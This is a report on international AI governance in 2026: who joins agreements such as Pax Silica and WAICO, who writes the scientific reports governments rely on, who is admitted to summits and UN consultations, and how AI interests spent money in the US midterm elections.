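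Members of Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, sign a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. After a second summit in June 2026, the declaration had 24 signatories, ten of them new, including the European Union, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan. The initiative's first practical project is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth.

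Participants in the Brookings dialogue said that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the American government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Wanting this is reasonable, but a country can get that reassurance without doing anything to make the models safer.

In November 2024, the United States and China also agreed that only humans, not AI, should have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This bilateral agreement is narrow, but it concerns a more serious risk than anything in Pax Silica.

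| Body or agreement | Led by | Participants | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | United States at its launch | Ten founding members | Risk: testing advanced models |
| Council of Europe convention | Council of Europe | 46 members, the EU, observers and six other states drafted it | Risk: human rights, democracy, rule of law |
| WAICO | China | 38 signatories | Access and development, with safety as one aim |
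| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories | Trade and supply chains |
| Nuclear launch agreement | United States and China | Two | Risk: AI control of nuclear weapons |

### Who writes the science that governments rely on

Governments also cooperate by sharing scientific evidence. They rely on the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which he co-chairs.

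Governments nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report but do not choose its text. Bengio and colleagues list China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among the nominating countries. They do not list the United States, though American universities and companies contributed heavily. Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisers then comment on a combined draft, as do senior researchers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

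The writers are a much less international group than the advisers. Of the 33 writers listed for the 2026 edition, almost all give affiliations in Europe or North America, a few work independently, and one is at Concordia AI in Beijing. None gives an affiliation in Africa or Latin America. An adviser from Kenya can point out that a chapter ignores conditions there, but someone elsewhere decides whether to rewrite it.

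The UN chose its panel through a more formal and more international process. Its *FAQ* describes an open call in the autumn of 2025 that drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 people for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and gender, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members of any nationality. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa to lead it.

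| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Countries and international organisations nominate the advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes | Over 30 writers under the chair | The 40 members, who may form working groups |
| Who reviews | Specialists, nominated advisers, senior researchers, companies, civil society | Members may consult outside experts informally; the UN does not review or approve findings |
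| Who supports the work | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff, including the ITU and UNESCO |

Like the Safety Report, the UN panel makes no policy recommendations. Its co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise its evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants in the Brookings dialogue saw the two reports converging on similar risks, from lost jobs to biosecurity. This agreement may reflect clear evidence, but it is weaker confirmation than agreement between two entirely separate groups, because the two efforts share a leader and draw on much of the same research.

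The panel was controversial before it published anything. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in August 2025, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the result as 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the idea of a panel but was concerned about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

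The dispute over the panel's independence continued after its preliminary report came out on 1 July. A week later, Tech Policy Press published a critique by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors, which Tanner and colleagues list in their guide to the summer's meetings. The critique's title says the report "does not establish its independence". This is a more modest charge than accusing someone of interference, and it puts the burden of proof on the panel.

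The panel does not appear to have answered the critique directly. Before the critique, when the report came out, the United Nations (2026) had described the panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat, which may not direct the scientific work.

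These rules protect fairly well against UN officials rewriting the findings, but less well against the influence of members' other ties. Some members come from the private sector, and they still have employers even though they serve in a personal capacity. Disclosure would be more convincing if outsiders could read the declarations and members with a conflict stepped aside, but the UN does not promise either in its FAQ. Ukraine's objection shows that governments also consider who nominated an expert, and disclosure can't change that.

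### Staff, priorities or rivalry

Many governments may take little part partly because they have too few trained people. Natorski finds that states differ in how much they do on AI even at the UN, where all of them are members, and attributes this partly to unequal diplomatic capacity. A small mission in New York may have one diplomat covering technology along with several other subjects. Some of the 72 states that missed the vote on the panel may have had nobody free to attend, although others may have wanted to avoid offending Washington.

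A shortage of staff is a better explanation for a country's absence from drafting and testing than for its failure to sign. A minister or ambassador can sign an agreement in an afternoon, which is how WAICO grew to 38 members within four months. Helping to write a convention takes years of meetings and people who understand both the law and the technology. If staff are the main obstacle, poorer countries should often sign agreements but rarely help write them, and that is roughly the pattern in these records.

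Governments choose different agreements because their priorities differ. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A government there has good reason to ask for computing power and training before it asks for tests of frontier models. In the debate on the UN panel, China urged the members to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

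African leaders have also joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July 2026 to pair heads of state with executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The presidents of Rwanda and other developing countries are evidently interested in AI, since they sit on the commission, but they may see being left behind as the greater danger.

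The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), from a Brazilian think-tank, offers similar evidence from national laws. By January 2025 it had found only three comprehensive AI laws in force, in the European Union, China and Peru. The European law sorts uses of AI by risk, the Chinese law emphasises state control, and the Peruvian law aims mainly at economic growth. Peru's law alone is too little evidence to generalise about the Global South, and a law that promotes growth may still protect people.

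Priorities may not fully explain which agreements governments join, because the agreements about access have also been the easiest to join. China opened WAICO to any interested country, whereas most of the early safety initiatives began with a few invited countries. To learn whether governments prefer access agreements or just had more chances to join them, someone would have to offer the same governments a risk agreement and an access agreement on equal terms and see which they joined.

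Rivalry between the great powers explains some of the most important absences, including the American vote against the UN panel and the lack of any G7 country in WAICO. But it also brought smaller countries more invitations when two rival "groups of friends" formed at the UN, after the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The American group, co-led by Morocco, has around 70 countries, and the Chinese group, co-led by Zambia, has around 80.

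Smaller states can also take part in both. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Participants in the Brookings dialogue worried that the two bodies would deepen the division of AI governance into an American and a Chinese camp, and that could still happen if either power starts to demand loyalty. For now, the rivalry may do more harm by worsening staff shortages, since the same few officials have to follow two sets of meetings.

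### Kenya

Kenya shows how widely a country with modest means can participate. Signing the Bletchley Declaration made it one of only six African countries in the UN advisory body's count. It has since joined the institute network and the Hiroshima Friends Group, and nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report. France involved it in the G7 discussions in June 2026. In July it became a founding member of WAICO, according to the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. In September it backed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models.

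Kenya does all this with a low national income. The Igarapé Institute names Kenya among the emerging leaders of Sub-Saharan Africa, but the region accounts for 15 of the 734 AI policies, laws and guidelines in its database, compared with 131 for the United States. The region's count rose from 3 in 2015–2019 to 12 in 2020–2024. The institute warns that its database may miss policies in countries that publish less.

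Kenya works with both Washington and Beijing and belongs to both the institute network and WAICO, so neither rivalry nor a preference for access has kept it from cooperating on risk. Low income alone is therefore unlikely to keep African governments out, although Kenya may be unusual in having officials who follow the subject closely. A neighbour with the same income but no such officials might never receive a first invitation, and early invitations probably lead to later ones.

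Membership has given Kenya less say over content, as the Safety Report's list of writers shows. When WAICO began, the Kenyan broadcaster KBC reported Guterres's remark that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). Kenya belongs to several international bodies on AI, but other governments set up all of them.

Three other African governments have come closer to convening, but each shares the role with a great power or an American company. Morocco and Zambia co-lead the two groups of friends at the UN, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched the AI for Good Global Commission with the head of the ITU and the chief executive of Salesforce.

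## Who is admitted to summits and United Nations consultations

Governments sign many of their joint declarations on AI at meetings, and the host of each meeting decides who else can attend. Since 2023 hosts have admitted far more people, but they have been slower to admit campaigners or academics to the sessions where heads of government and company leaders talk to each other.

### From a hundred guests to a public exhibition

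About 100 people took part in the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, over 1,000 in Paris in 2025, and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi in February 2026. Alanoca and Okolo (2026) compare these figures in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* but give none for Seoul in 2024. The totals are not directly comparable, because Bletchley was a small closed meeting, while New Delhi combined days of panels with an exhibition and admitted the general public. Most of the 600,000 therefore probably never attended a session with a minister.

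| Summit | Who could attend | Who set the agenda | What governments signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 100 guests, few from civil society | British government | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, 2024 | Invited guests | South Korean and British governments | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) |
| Paris, 2025 | Over 1,000 invited guests | French government, with a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders | A statement that more than 60 countries endorsed, without the United States or Britain |
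| New Delhi, 2026 | Anyone, for most of the week | Indian government, with working groups and expert groups | New Delhi Declaration, with 91 countries and organisations |

The AI summits opened their planning to more people before they opened the events themselves. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) write in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the working groups in Paris had variable impact and that access to the main summit remained restricted. France also consulted ordinary citizens before the summit. The New Delhi summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation.

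The early summits concentrated on frontier risks and safety research. According to *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026), by the Paris summit the host's main aim was to attract private investment in its own AI industry, and India had the same aim for its summit. Sinha reports that India expected more than $200 billion of investment over the following two years. A group worried about loss of control could therefore have attended in 2026, but it would have found much less interest in its subject than in 2023, when it probably would not have been invited.

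The inconsistency arises partly because the summit series has no secretariat or rules of its own, so each host decides whom to admit and how to use their advice. Switzerland's turn as host in 2027 became certain only at the New Delhi summit. A ministry can cope with a year's notice, but a small charity may already have committed its travel budget. The charity also can't learn from one summit how to influence the next.

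### New Delhi

The Indian government presents the summit as a success for wider participation and has some good evidence for this. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, says India advanced "AI for All" through equity, access and global cooperation. It also reports that 250,946 people took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours, a Guinness World Record. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Before the summit, the government set up working groups, published their results, and accredited events run by outside organisations. It also put civil society sessions on the official programme.

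The pledge shows a national campaign can reach a great many people, but it gave them no say in the summit. The working groups and official sessions are better evidence of openness, and even critics such as Hickok and colleagues acknowledge that India made room for civil society and for researchers from poorer countries.

The organisers did not permit civil society to attend on the fourth day, Thursday 19 February, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to an audience that included heads of state and senior executives. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House's science office, praised India at the summit for dropping the invitation-only rule, but noted that civil society was missing from the main discussions on the day the chief executives came. The security of visiting leaders is one possible reason, though it doesn't explain why the organisers admitted company heads but not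 human rights groups.

That day mattered most because it was also when the declaration says its participants gathered. Someone who attended panels on every other day of the summit could still miss the only occasion when the people able to change a government's or company's position were all together.

The summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which made the trip difficult for many people in East Asia and for Muslims everywhere. The dates kept some people away, though nobody appears to have counted how many. Governments evidently still took part, since China, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all endorsed the declaration. The timing was probably harder on individual researchers and campaigners, who had no embassy staff to send in their place.

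People admitted to the summit could still end up on the margins. Nelson made her remarks on its only all-women panel, which the organisers scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. That slot alone is weak evidence, because some panel has to come last. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, looked for a pattern in the official programme and the side events. According to Sinha, it found that the official emphasis on "democratising" AI had not brought more space for rights, privacy, discrimination or the distribution of benefits. Sinha gives no figures, so the share of sessions on those subjects is unclear. A count of sessions also wouldn't show how many people attended each one or who they were.

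### What New Delhi's endorsers signed

Reported numbers of endorsers vary, mostly because countries kept joining and some reports counted organisations as countries. On 21 February the minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the declaration (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Three days later the official total was 91 countries and organisations, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026).

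The Indian embassy in Belgrade has published the declaration, AI Impact Summit (2026), with an undated list of 89 names. The list contains 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. It includes Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers. Adding those two gives 89 countries and two organisations, which matches the official total of 91 given on 24 February. The figure of "more than 90 countries" in Hickok and colleagues' article is therefore slightly too high.

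The signatories span a wider geographical range than those of any earlier summit text. They include 12 African countries, though not Nigeria or South Africa, whereas only six African countries had joined any of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted in 2024. The United States and Britain, which had refused to endorse the Paris statement, signed this text, as did China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran.

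Such a varied group could agree partly because the declaration requires so little of them. The endorsers "take note" of voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks on subjects such as access to computing, skills and energy efficiency. In a paragraph on secure and trusted AI, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not contain the word "safety" or mention human rights. Hickok and colleagues also object that nobody is responsible for checking whether the endorsers keep their promises.

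Companies separately made two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Global Government Forum describes in *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Under one, frontier AI companies and Indian developers will produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. Governments badly need this information, but much of it exists only in the companies' records, and the companies can decide what to leave out.

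### Company heads at the leaders' table

France went further than India when it hosted the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. It invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI, along with several start-ups, to the working lunch with heads of government. They discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented, and they mention no union, consumer group or campaigner among the guests.

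The leaders then adopted nine declarations. One called for age-appropriate chatbots for children, action against AI-generated images of child abuse, and a shared framework to replace isolated national rules. Large companies often prefer one set of rules to many, but a parent whose child uses a service based abroad might too. Nothing on record shows whether the lunch changed any of the declarations.

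The executives were guests at Évian, but they are members of the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of roughly 44 people modelled on an earlier UN commission on broadband. Its members include the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Estonia, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, the heads of UN agencies, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical uses of AI, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. Several members' companies sell the chips, cloud services and models that wider access would require.

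The commission first met during the ITU's annual AI for Good summit in Geneva, which already had a reputation for closeness to industry. Alanoca and Okolo say that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 summit came from technology companies, and that the organisers censored the researcher Abeba Birhane on AI's effects on society. They call this corporate capture, in which a public process serves the firms it ought to examine. A high share of company speakers suggests capture but does not prove it. Regular changes to the summit's conclusions to suit the companies would be stronger evidence.

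Including the firms has advantages. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association's submission to the UN's consultation, argues that discussions need people with experience developing and deploying AI. Officials who have never seen an unreleased model may write rules that are impossible to follow or easy to evade. A chief executive can also make commitments on the spot, such as delaying a launch, that a minister would need months of legislation to obtain.

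But CCIA's argument doesn't justify letting industry take part "on equal footing with governments", as it wants. Expertise is a reason to hear companies' evidence, but it doesn't make them answerable to voters the way governments are. The argument from experience also applies to people outside the industry. A nurse who works with a diagnostic system or a driver whose shifts an algorithm assigns knows something about deployment that the developer may not.

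Who is admitted also affects who can answer executives. In New Delhi, Sam Altman defended AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Alanoca and Okolo consider the comparison misleading and argue that such claims go unchallenged when civil society is absent. They challenged it in an article six weeks later, but the ministers who heard the remark may not have read the article.

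### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN designed its Global Dialogue on AI Governance to include companies, researchers and civil society alongside governments. It invited all 193 member states to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN counted over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of more than 1,000 companies, charities, universities and other organisations. At least 30 member states sent no delegation, although the event is often described as a meeting of all 193.

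Accounts of the American role also conflict. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) write of "the absence of the United States", then more cautiously describe the country as outside or peripheral to the event. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, delivered the American remarks. The United States attended, but it sent an adviser to a meeting that attracted six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers.

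The General Assembly had set seven themes for the Dialogue in advance. Its president appointed two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to run the process. According to IISD's *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they drafted the meeting's themes and structure after consulting governments and others for several months. Aneja and Gupta welcomed the choice of two small countries as a move away from the usual Western hosts.

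Non-government participants had a more formal role in the Global Dialogue than at any of the summits. One government representative and one non-government representative co-chaired each of the four thematic discussions, and both kinds of co-chair could apply for the role. The main sessions, however, favoured governments. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) allowed two hours for the high-level governmental session and one hour for everyone else, which was too short for all 1,000 organisations to speak.

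The UN says it planned the Dialogue in Geneva without a negotiated text so that countries could take part on an equal footing. This helps small delegations, which don't need lawyers to argue over every clause. But without one, the meeting cannot commit anyone to anything. Aneja and Gupta complain that civil society, researchers and affected communities had already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn their evidence into obligations. They also found that it paid little attention to who causes the harms, and largely avoided surveillance and warfare.

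### How the UN sorted 1,532 submissions

The written consultation before the meeting received 1,532 submissions from organisations and individuals. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. These proportions are unusual in a field where most signatories, quoted sources and authors have come from Europe and North America. People could contribute in writing for free and without a visa, which probably helped.

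ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), an announcement the UN issued on the day the Dialogue opened, reports that only governments put capacity-building first in the consultation, while most other groups put safety first. It gives no numbers for any group, so the meaning of "first" depends on how the consultation form worked.

Respondents gave their type of organisation and their region on the form. OECD (2026), for example, appears as an international organisation with "Global" as its region. Respondents could then choose up to four of the General Assembly's seven themes that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement". CCG and GNI (2026), a joint submission by a Delhi law centre and the Global Network Initiative, a human rights body that includes technology companies, reproduces this question and shows the four-theme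 limit.

Respondents chose four of seven themes without ranking them, so the UN's "first" presumably means the theme that most members of a group selected. A ministry could select both capacity-building and safety, so safety may have come a close second or fifth among governments. The list of themes could also have affected the order. Someone worried about biased policing software could choose human rights, transparency and human oversight, or safe and trustworthy AI, whereas someone who wanted training for officials had one obvious choice.

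The phrase "active engagement by your entity" may have widened the difference between groups, because respondents could read it as asking what they work on as well as what they think most urgent. Governments run schools, train civil servants and build networks, so they might name capacity-building because it is part of their normal work. An organisation that campaigns for safety tests might name those tests for the same reason.

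The result therefore supports only the conclusion that, among those who chose to respond, governments selected capacity-building most often and most other groups did not. It doesn't show that governments care little about safety. The UN has published the submissions, so a researcher could count each group's selections to measure the difference.

The co-chairs' own summary reads more like the governments' answers than everyone else's. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

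- AI holds promise, provided that people weigh its risks and build capacity, not access alone;
- gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, and closing them takes investment and cooperation;
- human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count throughout an AI system's life;
- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

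Capacity has its own area and is mentioned in another, while safety, the top choice of most groups, has none. The co-chairs may have left safety out because they were recording agreement, and governments disagree more about safety than about training. That choice would still matter, because a summary of what everyone accepts tends to drop the demands that governments resist.

One such demand was for agreed "red lines" for AI. The Global Call made it in 2025, and the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) repeated it in April. Secretary-General António Guterres included red lines among his four priorities when he addressed the meeting. Afterwards, five civil society coalitions, including the Alliance, asked the co-chairs to name specific cases for prohibition, such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. The Alliance could present its demand and had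 the Secretary-General's support, but it had no power to decide the outcome, and none of the four areas of convergence mentions red lines.

Child protection did better, appearing in the summary, the G7 declarations and a pledge that Guterres announced in Geneva. Child-rights groups had campaigned for this, but most governments already found it easy to support.

### Attending, speaking, drafting and deciding

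Admission to a meeting can mean sitting in the room, speaking, helping to write the text, or settling the outcome. The table shows which of these applies to each of the main actors at New Delhi, Évian and Geneva.

| Actor | Attending | Speaking | Drafting | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | All main sessions | Leaders' sessions, and two hours of high-level plenary in Geneva | Declarations; two ambassadors wrote the Geneva summary | Whether to endorse a declaration |
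| Companies | New Delhi's fourth day, the Évian lunch, Geneva | All three, often directly to leaders | Their own voluntary commitments | Whether to keep those commitments |
| Civil society and academics | New Delhi except the leaders' day; Geneva | Panels, side events, a shared hour of high-level plenary in Geneva | Advice through working groups and submissions | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | Geneva | Presented its report in plenary | Its own report | Nothing |
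| General public | New Delhi except the leaders' day | Little opportunity | Written submissions to the UN | Nothing |

Companies, like charities, have no vote on a declaration, but they control the systems under discussion. They can ignore a voluntary text they dislike, while a charity can only publish an objection. Governments that want a company's investment or data also have a reason to avoid displeasing it. This difference is one reason the Global South Alliance asked the UN to stop treating civil society and business as a single group of "stakeholders", and to explain how it selects participants from outside government.

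Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but still keep them out of agenda-setting and decisions. They write that the hosts in New Delhi granted inclusion rather than negotiating it. All four co-authors lead or work for the two organisations that ran a side event there, so they have an interest in a larger role. But the declaration and the co-chairs' summary, both public, show the same gap between speaking and deciding.

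### Visas, costs and side events

Even when a meeting is open to everyone, some people can't afford to travel to it. Alanoca and Okolo warn about the cost of Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and the difficulty of getting a visa. The UN offered travel support to selected participants from developing countries. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry contributed money or help in kind. The list of contributors is public, as the General Assembly required, but it doesn't show how many people they helped.

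The five coalitions described further obstacles in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs' commitment to diversity, but said too few women and Indigenous people were heard at the Dialogue and there was little direct exchange between governments and everyone else. They asked the UN to help with visas, confirm speakers explicitly, and make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead. A campaigner in Lagos who learns only days before a panel that she is speaking may not be able to get a visa in time.

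Groups with little access to the main programme have organised their own events. In New Delhi, the Global Network Initiative and the Delhi law centre held a meeting for over 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Other gatherings around the summits include the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS), the Global South AI Research Colloquium and AI Safety Connect. Alanoca and Okolo observe that these gatherings have become more formal as the official summits have narrowed. They now serve people who work on AI ethics and AI safety, two communities that have often kept apart.

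Side events can also feed into official processes. The organisers of PAIRS used the UN consultation to argue for drawing on the public's wish to join the debate (Davies, 2026, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). In Geneva, 59 side events accompanied the Dialogue, with about 100 additional speakers and moderators. The events covered subjects that the main sessions had little time for, including disinformation, certification and the role of parliaments.

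Side events usually take place without the people who have the power to decide, but one meeting in Geneva was a partial exception. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, its two co-chairs spoke to civil society, academics and companies at the Palais des Nations, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. The participants split into four groups, and all four broadly agreed that international meetings on AI had created places to talk but had not been open about how outsiders' contributions affect the outcome (Global Network Initiative). The meeting came too late to change the Dialogue's programme, but the co-chairs had probably not yet finished their summary.

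## Who pays for awareness work, and who lacks money

A large AI company can easily afford to send someone to Geneva, but a volunteer group might have to spend much of its yearly budget on the trip. The largest recent spending on influencing AI policy went into the American elections of November 2026. Technology companies and investors supplied most of that money, including much of what went to candidates who favour stricter rules.

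### Where the numbers come from

Election filings are the most reliable record of spending, because American law requires political committees to report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission. Much of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used the filings to calculate that two rival networks of committees, Leading the Future and Public First, spent a total of $50.7 million on party primaries in 2026.

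Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a little-known site's summary of an article by Sledge, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. The filings might therefore show a company's name but not who was behind it or where the money went next. A watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

Other groups reveal even less about their funding. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) defines "dark money" groups as those that spend on elections without disclosing where their money comes from. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that one such group, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says it has $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres.

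Filings also don't show what voters heard. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI. Such spending can change AI policy without raising awareness of AI risks.

Lobbying registers are less informative. Companies that lobby the American federal government report their total spending and a list of subjects, but they don't have to say how much they spent on each subject or which side they took. Amazon's total therefore includes much spending unrelated to AI, and a company asking for tougher safety tests can look the same as one trying to stop them.

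Foundations' grant databases usually name the recipient, amount and purpose of each grant. However, each foundation decides what to include and how quickly to add it, and the databases omit gifts that rich people make directly.

Groups' own statements are the least reliable source, but they are often the only one for small groups. In Vael Gates's November 2026 review of grassroots groups, for example, the groups wrote their own entries. A group knows its needs better than outsiders do, but one seeking donors also has a reason to stress them.

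### The largest sums

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single, light-touch national approach to AI regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz. The network had earlier announced commitments of $140 million. It spent at least $54 million on the midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Newspaper stories have used all three figures to describe its size.

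The Public First network supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, part of the network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. By its own count, the network spent more than $63 million on the midterms. The side that favours regulation may therefore have outspent Leading the Future, contrary to the usual picture of a rich industry facing poor campaigners. It could do so largely because Anthropic disagrees with the other frontier companies about regulation.

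Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First from spending the company's money on elections, although Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the network's super PACs. The restriction probably has less effect than it seems to, because the network can use Anthropic's money for policy work and save its other donations for candidates.

Meta planned to spend a further $65 million on state elections through two committees of its own. Campaign Legal Center estimated in September that AI companies, executives and investors had together given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. That total includes money from Anthropic as well as its opponents, so it doesn't measure the industry's opposition to regulation.

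The Alliance for a Better Future, a new coalition concerned with children and workers, does work closer to awareness-raising in the ordinary sense. It told Fox News that it expected to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on targeted advertising and public education. Its first video showed parents telling Congress how chatbots had harmed their children. Its policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which conservative families may already trust.

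| Payer or campaign | Amount | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million on the midterms | The group's own count, in NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million on the midterms | Press report, in NDTV Profit |
| Meta's state committees | $65 million | Announced plans, in the Los Angeles Times |
| Dark money group for data centres | $50 million | The group's claim, in Moore |
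| Alliance for a Better Future | $10 million or more in 2026 | The group's forecast, in Fox News |
| Future of Life Institute's campaign | $8 million | Campaign budget |

Anthropic gave Public First Action about $40 million, five times the cost of the Future of Life Institute's campaign. AI was still not the biggest interest in the election by spending. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

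Foundation grants are mostly much smaller. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in newsrooms such as the Guardian's, offers institutional grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more, according to *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), an opinion column hostile to Anthropic. By comparison, the two election networks spent over $20 million on one congressional primary.

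### One expensive primary

That primary was in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI law, sought the Democratic nomination for the House of Representatives. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the race at $21.3 million. NDTV Profit reports slightly more, with $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost in June, although the network supporting him had spent almost twice as much as the one opposing him.

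Winning the race didn't help Leading the Future much. OpenAI employees objected so strongly afterward that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not donate again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though he has an obvious interest in seeing his defeat that way. But the attack did draw attention to the advertisements' funders, which was presumably not the aim of a campaign designed to avoid mentioning AI.

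Both networks then became more cautious. By late October, when Sledge published his analysis, only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI systems it hadn't asked for. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash, so it wasn't short of money.

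### How to read the winners' records

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money in November. Six races are too few to tell whether the committee changed any result or just picked candidates who would have won anyway. If each candidate had a three-in-four chance without its help, all six would win about 18% of the time. That figure would be higher if most of them belonged to the party that did well that year, because their chances would then rise together.

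In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) reported that Democrats were on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats the morning after the vote. He argued that this was not "the AI election" and that AI did not decide most people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures.

The larger networks' records have the same weakness. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, with two races still uncalled, while 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. But Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. Earlier in the year, CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, and that Bores was the only Public First Action candidate who had lost.

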